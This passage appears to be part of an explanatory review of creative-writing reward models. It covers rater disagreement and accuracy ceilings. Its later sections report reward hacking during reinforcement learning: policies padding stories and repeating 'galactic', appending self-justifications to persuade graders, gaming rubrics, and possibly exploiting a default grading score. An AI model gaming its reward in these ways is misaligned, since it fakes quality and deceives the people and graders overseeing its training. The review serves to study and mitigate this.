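The low reliability may overstate the problem for reward models. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still prefer the same response in every pair. But agreement on one factor was worse than chance, which suggests that the psychiatrists sometimes ranked responses differently too.

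*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over three essay answers in a Thai bar exam. One examiner marked all three strictly, and two others marked all three leniently. Everyone had noticed the same missing citation, but the marking regulation didn't specify a grade for such an answer. An LLM judge's measured accuracy would depend on which reading the researchers treated as correct, even though both fit the regulation.

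### Which published scores are close to their ceiling?

Very few benchmarks have both a model's score and a measure of agreement for the same labels. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a graphic design benchmark, has both. Panels of five professional designers ranked images generated by four models. None of the existing scorers tested matched the panel's majority more than 55% of the time, while a small model trained on the rankings reached 61.1%. The researchers put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%, but a model could in principle predict the panel better than a single designer can, so the limit for models may be higher.

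| Test | What the label records | Best score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary passages from Chung and colleagues | Majority of three readers | 68% | 57–77% |
| Research reports | Trained experts' choices | 66% | 71–83% for one expert |
| Designs from Zhu and colleagues | Majority of five designers | 61% | 74% or more |
| *New Yorker* captions far apart in rank | Average of many ratings | 82% | Close to 100% |
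| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Agreement of at least two of three annotators | 69%, or a doubtful 82% | Unknown, probably high |
| LitBench | Reddit upvotes | 81% | Unknown, at least about 80% |
| LM Arena | One visitor's vote | 65% | Unknown, at least about 65% |

Of the four scores whose ceiling can be estimated, only the first may be near its limit. The same κ gives a ceiling of 57% to 69% for one reader and 57% to 77% for the majority of three, and 68% is in the middle of the second range. The research-report model could still gain at least five points, and up to 26 if its test labels are majority votes.

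The scores on WritingPreferenceBench are probably well below their ceiling, because *Beyond Correctness* kept only pairs with a clear winner. Disagreement among readers can't easily explain why many scorers had accuracy close to 50%.

The ceiling is harder to estimate for LitBench because Fein and colleagues inferred its labels from upvote counts. It must be at least about 80%, because models have reached that score. Accuracy seems to flatten there as models grow, which could equally be due to luck in the votes or to limits on what models can learn from these pairs. Crowd workers agreed with LitBench's model 57% of the time, but they read machine-written stories, so this result can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

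The ceiling for LM Arena depends on how much its voters agree. If they agreed as often as OpenAI's contractors, the ceiling would be 73% to 84%, which is 8 to 19 points above the best score of 65%. If they agreed as little as general readers did on prompted excerpts, the ceiling would be at most 66%, and 65% would be close to the highest possible score.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 10,794 LMArena comparisons on creative and everyday requests, 18% of them about creative writing and literature. On two held-out sets, seven reward models had average accuracies between 60.0% and 68.7%. The same models ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Large improvements on checkable tasks came with much smaller ones here. A low ceiling on accuracy could explain this, but so could training data with little information about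 taste.

Estimates of "label noise" can't replace a measure of agreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 47.77% of the labels in SHP, a large collection of Reddit preferences, are noisy. That figure is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. If the model can't predict the votes, Cleanlab may flag nearly half of them even if every vote records a sincere preference. The figure therefore doesn't show that a perfect model would match only 52% of the labels.

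The same method flags only 3.58% of HelpSteer, although annotators often disagreed in its later versions. The SHP figure is also weak evidence about LitBench, where researchers filtered the votes and models reached about 80% accuracy.

### How much accuracy survives a change of readers?

A reward model may predict one readership perfectly and still do badly with another. Suppose the majorities of two readerships agree on a share *g* of pairs, and the second readership gives its favourite a share *q* of its votes. A model that always names the first readership's favourite will match a random reader from the second with probability

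$$gq + (1-g)(1-q)$$

With *g* at 75% and *q* at 70%, the score is 0.525 + 0.075 = 60%, ten points below what a model of the second readership could reach. More labels from the first readership can't close that gap. If the majorities agree on only half of the pairs, the score falls to 50%, however much the second readership's members agree with each other.

This calculation assumes that the second readership is equally divided on every pair. In practice, two readerships probably disagree most about pairs that are close for both. Suppose the second readership splits 75 to 25 where the majorities agree and 55 to 45 where they don't. Its average split is still 70 to 30, but the transferred model now scores 67.5%, only 2.5 points below the ceiling. How much accuracy the model loses when the readers change therefore depends on whether the two readerships merely break near-ties differently or have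 strong opposing preferences.

Experts and general readers seem to differ in both ways. On the prompted excerpts, a model that always chose the human text would match 73% of experts' choices and 43% of general readers'. Experts had a strong preference, but general readers were nearly evenly split, so always choosing one side would predict their choices little better than chance.

WQRM, the reward model trained on experts' edits, scored 51% on LM Arena. An even split among voters can't explain this score, because the version of Gemma3-12B that Li and colleagues trained reached 65% on the same votes. Experts and chatbot users may want different things from these texts. But WQRM is an imperfect model of expert taste, and it may be unable to rank two whole chatbot answers. Experts would have to judge the LM Arena pairs to show which explanation is right.

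### Noise or lasting taste?

The ceilings described so far apply to a model that doesn't know who is reading. Knowing the reader helps only if people have stable tastes. When readers split 70:30 between A and B, a model that knows the reader could reach 100% accuracy if 70% of readers always pick A and the rest always pick B, but it can't exceed 70% if every reader picks A seven times in ten.

Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their 60 readers on 90 of that reader's choices, then tested it on the other ten. They repeated this ten times with different test pairs. ModernBERT-Large, the small model behind WQRM, averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a version that predicted the majority choice of three readers. Since one model shared by all readers could score at most about 69% on single readers, 75.8% would be strong evidence that readers have stable personal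 tastes.

The result is probably too high, though. The researchers trained each model for ten rounds, checked it on the same ten test pairs after every round and kept the best score. If the ten checks were independent, a model that guessed at random would get a best score of about 74% on average. Each round builds on the one before, so the checks aren't independent and the true inflation is smaller, but the paper doesn't give enough information to estimate it. The majority model had about 200 test pairs per check, so choosing its best round raised its score much less.

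Methods that didn't pick their best round did worse. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored about 62% on personal preferences, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61% when given a profile written from the reader's earlier choices. Without any examples, o4-mini predicted the majority preference of three readers about as well as the trained model, at roughly 68%. If readers split in the same proportion on every pair, 68% would correspond to about 62% on single readers, so the personal logistic regression shows no clear advantage over a judge given no information about the reader.

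Other results do suggest lasting tastes. When the researchers grouped readers by their choices, one group of nine favoured suspenseful passages, and all nine had said beforehand that they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers. Another reader chose passages with dialogue far more consistently than anyone else. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) used five collections of human and machine stories to train a model for each reader on measurable features of the texts, then grouped readers by the features that best predicted their ratings.

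Readers may have disagreed more about these passages than they would about the pairs a reward model is usually given. Each passage was 150 words long, and most pairs combined unrelated excerpts from old novels, modern fiction, poetry or a story forum. A reader who dislikes love poems could reject one for its subject alone. Two drafts written for the same prompt share a subject, so readers have fewer differences to disagree about.

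Readers also have tastes in common. Only six of the 60 readers preferred human passages to machine ones overall, and as a group they liked suspense and vivid imagery and disliked fragmented sentences. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) cites a model that used only features of the text to explain 61% of the variation in how participants in a literary survey rated novels. The participants rated literary standing, so their ratings reflect prestige as well as enjoyment.

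Zhu and colleagues point out that the total amount of disagreement doesn't distinguish noise from incompatible tastes. They therefore looked at how closely designers' rankings matched, how decisive the majority was, and whether the majority's preferences were circular, such as favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. On every criterion, the designers agreed more than random raters would. They agreed about twice as much on typography and spatial accuracy as on colour harmony, perhaps because a misspelled word or a misplaced object is closer to an error than to a matter of taste.

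No designer preferred one image to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Someone who compared all six pairs of four images and chose at random would contradict themselves this way about five times out of eight, so the designers clearly weren't guessing. But they kept comparing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed contradictions, and consistency within one session doesn't show that they would make the same choices a month later.

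### Twenty-five readers per pair

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents Infinity-Chat, the collection best suited to studying disagreement. It contains about 26,000 open-ended requests that people sent to chatbots, 58% of them for creative content. For each of 50 requests, the researchers collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 votes on each of ten pairs of responses. Votes often split almost evenly, although some pairs had a clear winner.

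Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four LLM judges. Correlations were weaker among responses of similar quality and among those on which people disagreed most. They conclude that current models apply a single standard of quality and fail to identify when different answers are equally good.

Some of that drop would happen with any scorer. If researchers remove the best and worst responses, the true averages of the rest vary less, while the random error in the average ratings stays the same. Ratings on a five-point scale might have a standard deviation of about one point, which gives an average of 25 ratings a standard error of 0.2. When the true averages differ by no more than that, even a perfect scorer would correlate poorly with the observed averages. The result therefore shows that models are less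 useful for close choices, but not how much of the problem lies with the models.

The same paper suggests that readers may disagree so often because the texts they compare are so similar. When 25 language models each wrote 50 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, nearly all the responses compared time to a river or a weaver. Across 100 requests, responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. If both texts in a pair compare time to a river, readers have little basis for a strong preference. More varied drafts could raise the ceiling on accuracy even with the same readers.

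### Predicting the spread of opinion

A standard reward model can't distinguish a story that everyone finds decent from one that half of readers love and half dislike, if both win the same share of comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a reward model to output two numbers for each response, the mean *r* of its value to readers and the standard deviation *s*. The probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is then

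$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.

Pairwise votes can't determine both the means and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two quality thresholds. Suppose the lower threshold is 0 and the upper one is 1. If 84% of readers place a story above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one, the story has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If those figures are 69% and 50% for another story, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, which means readers disagree about it more.

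On four datasets with split votes, the method beat other reward models at predicting preferences and at choosing responses. However, none of the four is a creative-writing dataset. The threshold labels also came from other reward models and LLM judges, so the predicted spread may reflect those models' scores as well as disagreement among readers.

Predicting the spread of readers' ratings doesn't raise the ceiling on how accurately a model can predict one reader's choice, because its best guess is still the response with the higher mean rating. But a developer can use the spread to see when picking that response is risky. A greeting-card company might prefer a poem that few people dislike, while a literary magazine might accept one that divides its readers.

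### Asking readers what they want

A reward model can also take a reader's criteria as part of its input. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of LMArena answers and suggest, for each answer, what someone who preferred it might value. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the answer that fits the stated criteria. It was right 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1.

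These scores measure how well a model applies criteria, so they don't show that knowing a reader's criteria almost eliminates disagreement. GPT-4o saw both answers before writing criteria to fit one of them, and that answer counted as the correct choice. A real reader who asked for "concise and direct" might choose the other answer. Readers may not know what they want, or may want different things from one story to the next.

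Chung and colleagues used real survey answers from their readers, but the answers helped much less. The best model that used the survey predicted new readers' choices 63% of the time. Part of that score may come from tastes all the readers shared, because the model started from a common set of preferences and adjusted it for each person. Combining the survey with a reader's past choices didn't beat training on the choices alone.

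### Is the limit in the readers or in the averaging?

Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, argues that the limit is built into preference data. He writes that annotators disagree on 30% to 50% of subtle comparisons and that extra computing power amplifies this noise. He proposes replacing vague questions with explicit requirements. In his study, agreement among five annotators was κ = 0.42 when they judged whether a response was good medical advice, but κ = 0.73 when they judged whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged dangerous combinations.

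The second question is easier partly because it covers less. A response could satisfy both requirements and still be bad advice, just as a story could meet every point in a brief and still be dull. Ball, whose company Superficial Labs developed the method he proposes, concedes that beauty, novelty and humour are hard to specify and still require learning from preferences. His range of disagreement rates also allows very different ceilings. If readers disagree on 50% of pairs, the ceiling is 50%, but if they disagree on 30%, it could be as high as 82%.

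Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, blames the averaging of preferences instead. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will serve the 60% and repeatedly disappoint the same 40%. She argues for models that adapt to each user within common safety limits, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark of personalised tasks. Those gains don't establish that fiction readers' tastes are equally predictable.

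For a shared reward model, both arguments lead to the same ceiling. They differ over how much a personal model could add, which depends on how often readers would repeat their own choices. The earlier formula applies here, with *a* as the share of pairs on which a reader makes the same choice twice, provided the reader isn't just repeating the first choice from memory. If readers repeat 85% of their choices, a personal model's ceiling would be between 85% and 92%. If they repeat only 60%, it would be between 60% and 72%, however much information the model had about them.

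## What happens when a model is trained against a writing reward?

The reward keeps rising, but the writing usually improves for a while and then gets worse. In one recent experiment, a model trained for 200 steps against LitBench's reward model ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Researchers have found several ways to delay this decline, but they have mostly relied on other language models to judge whether the stories are better.

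### Why training exposes faults that a benchmark misses

A benchmark tests a reward model on preselected texts, but during training the policy writes the texts and learns to produce more of whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates some kind of story, the policy will tend to learn to write that kind.

Suppose a reward model judges stories sensibly, except that it scores any story about a galactic war three points too high, and that one story in a thousand is about a galactic war. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such stories, so the fault would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A policy that writes 512 stories per training step would produce one roughly every two steps. That story would outscore the others written for the same prompt, so training would make galactic wars more likely. Later batches would then contain more of them, which would make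 them more likely still.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often 16. Each response gets an advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive a rough condition for when this helps. To a first approximation, one training step changes the average quality of the policy's output by

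$$\Delta J \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}[R \cdot A]$$

where *R* is the score an expert would give a response, *A* is its advantage under the reward model and η is the size of the step. Advantages average zero within a group, so quality rises only if the reward model and the expert tend to favour the same responses to a prompt. The average covers only what the policy writes at that moment, so a reward model can be a good guide at step 1 and a bad one at step 200. Ye and Benton found that agreement with their expert fell during training, and that quality sometimes dropped while agreement was still positive.

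### Two hundred steps against LitBench's reward model

The "galactic" experiment comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a finished chat model, on the 12,414 prompts in LitBench's training set. The reward was the score from LitBench's scalar model, which agrees with Reddit votes on about 78% of test pairs. At each step the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, for a total of 102,400 stories over the run.

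EQ-Bench's creative-writing test served as an outside check. The policy writes 96 stories, and an LLM judge, in this case GLM 5.2, scores each one from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. The final score is an average on a scale from 0 to 100. When the policy was trained against the reward model alone, its score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by step 200, while the reward kept rising.

The researchers also tested the policy on 971 prompts outside its training set, and almost all of its final stories contained "galactic". Habits spread to the reasoning the model writes before a story, although this reasoning was never given to the reward model. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum LitBench's data comes from, rose from 1% to 59%.

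A four-point drop seems small for a model that had become so repetitive. The EQ-Bench judge reads one story at a time, so it can mark down a bad story about a galactic war but can't penalize its similarity to the previous 90. LitBench's reward model has the same limitation, which is partly why the repetition could spread.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but adds penalties for faults as they appear. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 groups, with their reward scores and a label showing whether each beat its group's average. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour and describes them as penalties. A new penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, a further check discards duplicates, and each round adds at most one. A smaller language model then checks every new story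 against the current list, and each fault costs half a point:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for story *y* written for prompt *x*, and $h_j$ is 1 if the story shows fault *j* and 0 otherwise. A penalty stays on the list until no sampled story triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

| Reward | EQ-Bench peak | EQ-Bench average, steps 150–200 | EQ-Bench at step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
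|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The two scorers rank the policies differently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.26 points means readers should prefer the first policy's stories about 78% of the time. The EQ-Bench judge scored those stories almost five points lower than the other policy's. At least one of the scorers is a poor guide to what readers would choose, and the researchers did not ask any readers which stories they preferred.

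A developer could also stop training at the peak, which would give a score of 58.9. Dynalize's final policy scores 1.6 points higher than that, and its best checkpoint scores 3.2 points higher. The 58.9 and the best checkpoint's score are both slightly inflated, because each is the highest of several scores on the same benchmark.

GLM 5.2 proposed 15 penalties for stories. The first, at step 10, was for pseudo-profound dialogue, in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other ("I want to die." "You are dead."). The second was for garbled text, including stray Chinese characters in English sentences. At step 40, it proposed a penalty for inflated stakes, giving the example of a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. Later penalties were more like an editor's notes, such as one for a villain who gives up his beliefs after a short speech and one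 for a twist in which the hero's shameful act turns out to have saved many lives.

Four of the 15 are mainly about padding, such as repeated confrontations and epilogues that restate the theme. LitBench's pairs don't favour longer stories, but they include none over about 1,500 words. The policy's padded stories ran to 2,000 or 2,500 words, so it had moved to lengths for which the reward model had no training data.

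The list of penalties partly reflects GLM 5.2's instructions, which mention length inflation and formulaic endings as typical faults and so made it likely to report them. Some penalties also cover things that readers might enjoy. A line from the prompt can make a good refrain, and the forum's readers often like a twist. GLM 5.2 also graded the stories on EQ-Bench, so part of the improvement may be that the policy learned to write what GLM 5.2 scores highly.

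### The same decline in counselling

Baldo and colleagues ran the same experiment on counselling, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The outside test was MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6. The score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 with the reward model alone, compared with a peak of 3.92 and a final 3.80 with Dynalize. Two further judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also rated Dynalize higher on the same conversations. A bias specific to GLM 5.2 is therefore unlikely to explain the counselling result, but the researchers did not repeat this check on stories.

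After training without penalties, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In one conversation, a patient says only that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone answers with a review of the patient's week, a plan for that morning's family brunch and three suggested exercises. The Dynalize policy asks what happened in the moment. A psychologist comparing two single replies might reasonably prefer the more thorough one, but a patient would soon tire of getting such thorough replies every time.

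The researchers then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000, each matching a high-scoring reply that had none of the known faults with a reply that had at least one. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained against the new model showed the same rise and decline.

At least five of the 15 faults in this second run closely resemble old ones, including asking several questions at once and restating at length what the patient said. The paper nevertheless describes the faults as mostly different. Another fault, replies as short as "Night.", is nearly the opposite of an old one. Retraining therefore did not reliably remove even the faults it targeted. The preferred replies all had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new pairs probably carried over many of its preferences. The result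 is stronger evidence against this simple repair than against better preference data in general.

Longer conversations didn't solve the problem either. When the policy wrote up to four replies in a row, the reward model's input included earlier replies that began with "Okay", but the MindEval score still rose and then fell.

### Rewards from comparing drafts

When the reward is a scalar score, the policy can keep pushing it up without limit. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba study mainly of Chinese writing, used comparisons instead. The policy writes a group of 16 responses, and the algorithm picks one at random as a temporary reference. A generative reward model critiques each of the others against it. A response that beats the reference earns +1, and any other earns −1. Because the reference is one of the policy's own responses, it improves as the policy does.

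| Reward model | Accuracy on creative-writing pairs | WritingBench | Developers' own test | Average length | Length of self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.7% | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise generative | 57.5% | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

*The last four columns describe policies trained from the same base model. The paper does not state the unit of length.*

Training against the less accurate reward model produced the better policy, at least on the developers' own test. The policy trained with the scalar reward learned to append long explanations of how well it had met the request, and some of its responses turned into gibberish. It still got the highest WritingBench score of any model in the comparison, ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Gains on WritingBench therefore need support from another measure, especially after reinforcement learning.

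*Writing-Zero* can't show that pairwise comparison itself made the difference, because the two policies also had different training algorithms and their reward models were trained on different data. The score on the developers' test comes from another reward model that the same team trained. People judged only a second pair of policies, which had started from a fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, the policy with the pairwise reward did better than its starting point 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. Against the policy with the scalar reward, it had 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties. If those two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

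*Rewarding Creativity* has stronger human evidence. Its policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, continued stories from an outline and earned ±1 by the same random-reference method. Annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts:

| The trained policy against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard training with a scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
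| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly due to earlier training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, but the first row shows that the reward also improved the writing considerably. When *Rewarding Creativity* replaced the generative reward model with the scalar one and kept the same optimisation method, the version trained with the generative model won 62.7% of comparisons. The scalar model could barely predict screenwriters' choices, so this mostly shows that a reward model with some skill trains a better writer than one with almost none.

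Comparing drafts doesn't remove the incentive to pad. *UniCreative* also rewards a draft for beating a randomly chosen draft for the same prompt, with 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss. But its policies drifted towards greetings that were too long and novels that were too short, so it deducts up to 5 points for the wrong length. It deducts another 5 if the model plans a short text or fails to plan a long one. These two penalties can outweigh the judgement of quality.

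With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 on WritingBench, and from 73.7 to 80.8 on the benchmark's literature and art section. On short Chinese greetings, the share rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Language models graded both tests, and *UniCreative*'s reward model had trained on preferences from the same greetings collection.

### Separate checks for instructions

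Some requirements in creative writing can be checked objectively, such as a slogan's word limit. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project of Tencent's Hunyuan team, trained a scalar writing reward model on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. Training Qwen2.5-32B against that reward alone raised its WritingBench score from 6.14 to 7.05 according to the paper's results table, or to 6.35 according to its text. But the model's score on ComplexBench, which tests how well models follow complicated instructions, fell from 74.8% to 68.4%.

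A fixed penalty may be too small to stop this, because a well-written draft that breaks the rules can still beat the group's average. Liao and colleagues therefore recalculate the penalty for every group. If *k* of *n* drafts break a rule, and the best of those has reward $r_{\max}$, each of them loses at least

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where γ is how far below the new average they should end up. Suppose three drafts have rewards that add up to 19, and the only one that breaks a rule has a reward of 8. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The draft's reward drops to 4, the group's average drops to 5, and training now discourages the draft.

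With this method, Qwen2.5-32B scored 7.93 on WritingBench and 79.0% on ComplexBench. Human experts preferred the method's output in 72.75% of comparisons. The check removes one way of getting an undeserved reward, but a story about a galactic war would still pass if its format and length were right.

### Rubrics can be gamed too

DeepSeek moved from scalar reward models to rubric-guided judging, which raises the question of whether written criteria are harder to exploit. A rubric at least gives the policy a definition of what counts as good. *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, has a language model score each item in a rubric, then divides the total by the maximum possible to get a reward between 0 and 1. If scoring fails, the reward defaults to 0.4. A policy whose stories usually score below 0.4 could in principle raise its reward by writing something the grader can't score.

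A more common problem is that most criteria test whether something is present. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on medical questions in which such criteria made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. After training, the grader with the rubric preferred the new model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. A fiction rubric that rewards sensory detail, an inner conflict and a surprise could similarly produce stories that contain all three but are tiring to read.

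*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another exploit, in which models write long evaluations of their own answers to persuade the grader. The self-justifications in *Writing-Zero* are much the same, so this exploit occurs with both rubrics and scalar rewards.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training with rubric rewards also makes performance rise and then decline on tasks unlike those in training. It leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step so that the policy can't tailor its writing to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, and the two methods could be combined. Neither can reward a quality that nobody thought to write down, which is Baldo and colleagues' main argument for keeping preference models.

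### Feedback in words from a stand-in expert

Another approach is to keep consulting an expert as the policy changes. Ye and Benton tested this with Qwen3-8B, which wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert and gave each story a written assessment and a score out of 100. The reward model was a second copy of Qwen3-8B, which they updated with new assessments during training.

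They trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 samples, which raised the average score by 39 points. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

| What the reward model received | Expert assessments | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | For monitoring only | 8% |
| A rubric, rewritten as training went on | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
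| Fine-tuning on full assessments, small version | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning on full assessments, large version | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped the first time but hardly at all after that, while fine-tuning kept working across several updates. The researchers suggest that once a policy has optimised against a reward model, changing the prompt can no longer correct the reward model's judgement enough.

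The written feedback mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a scalar reward model on the same number of the expert's scores as the large version in the table, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. With the smaller amount of data, feedback alone worked as well as feedback with scores. But on LitBench, written rationales lowered accuracy. Reasoning may therefore help a reward model withstand training more than it improves accuracy on a fixed set of pairs.

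A model served as both teacher and final judge, so the experiment shows that a small model can learn Claude Opus 4.1's preferences, but not that it can learn a novelist's. When the researchers trained directly on the expert's scores for longer, the policy's stories lost their variety, and the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand. The 39-point gain was measured at that point.

### Why the stories grow alike

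Models usually start losing variety well before they are trained against a writing reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 stories per prompt at each stage of the development of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated how many of the 16 were effectively different in meaning. The number fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after full post-training. An LLM judge nevertheless preferred the later models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

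The stories became more alike while their vocabulary became more varied, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the change. Across 15 tasks, most of the loss of variety in meaning came from the first training stage, in which the model imitates example answers. In the models trained to reason at length, that stage removed 62% of the variety, and later stages changed little. In the models trained to answer directly, imitation removed 38% and preference training another 23%. The final reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards, so these results don't show how much variety a writing reward would remove.

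*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found that larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found a similar loss within individual stories. They gave the openings of human stories to four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared the continuations with the originals. Human writers dwell on a subject for several sentences and then jump to another. On *New Yorker* stories, the base model's jumps were 8% less uneven than the human writers', and the gap grew to 15% after imitation training and about 22% after the later stages. Surprise and conflict also gave way to neutral emotion. The final model wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a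 free self-publishing site.

Changing how a model generates text after training recovers little of this variety. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning models from reasoning before they wrote, the stories became only slightly more varied. They also cite earlier work in which more random sampling didn't restore the variety lost in training.

Changing the training reward addresses the problem more directly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model on more creative writing, then rewards it for producing groups of stories that differ from one another and meet a basic standard of quality. *Narrative Flattening* describes two other methods that work on preference data. One builds pairs in which the rarer of the good responses wins, and the other gives extra weight to unusual responses.

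A reward for differences between stories in the same group would probably have discouraged the policy from writing 16 stories about galactic wars for one prompt. But a policy could still earn the reward by writing the same 16 kinds of story for every prompt, unless the reward also compared stories across prompts.
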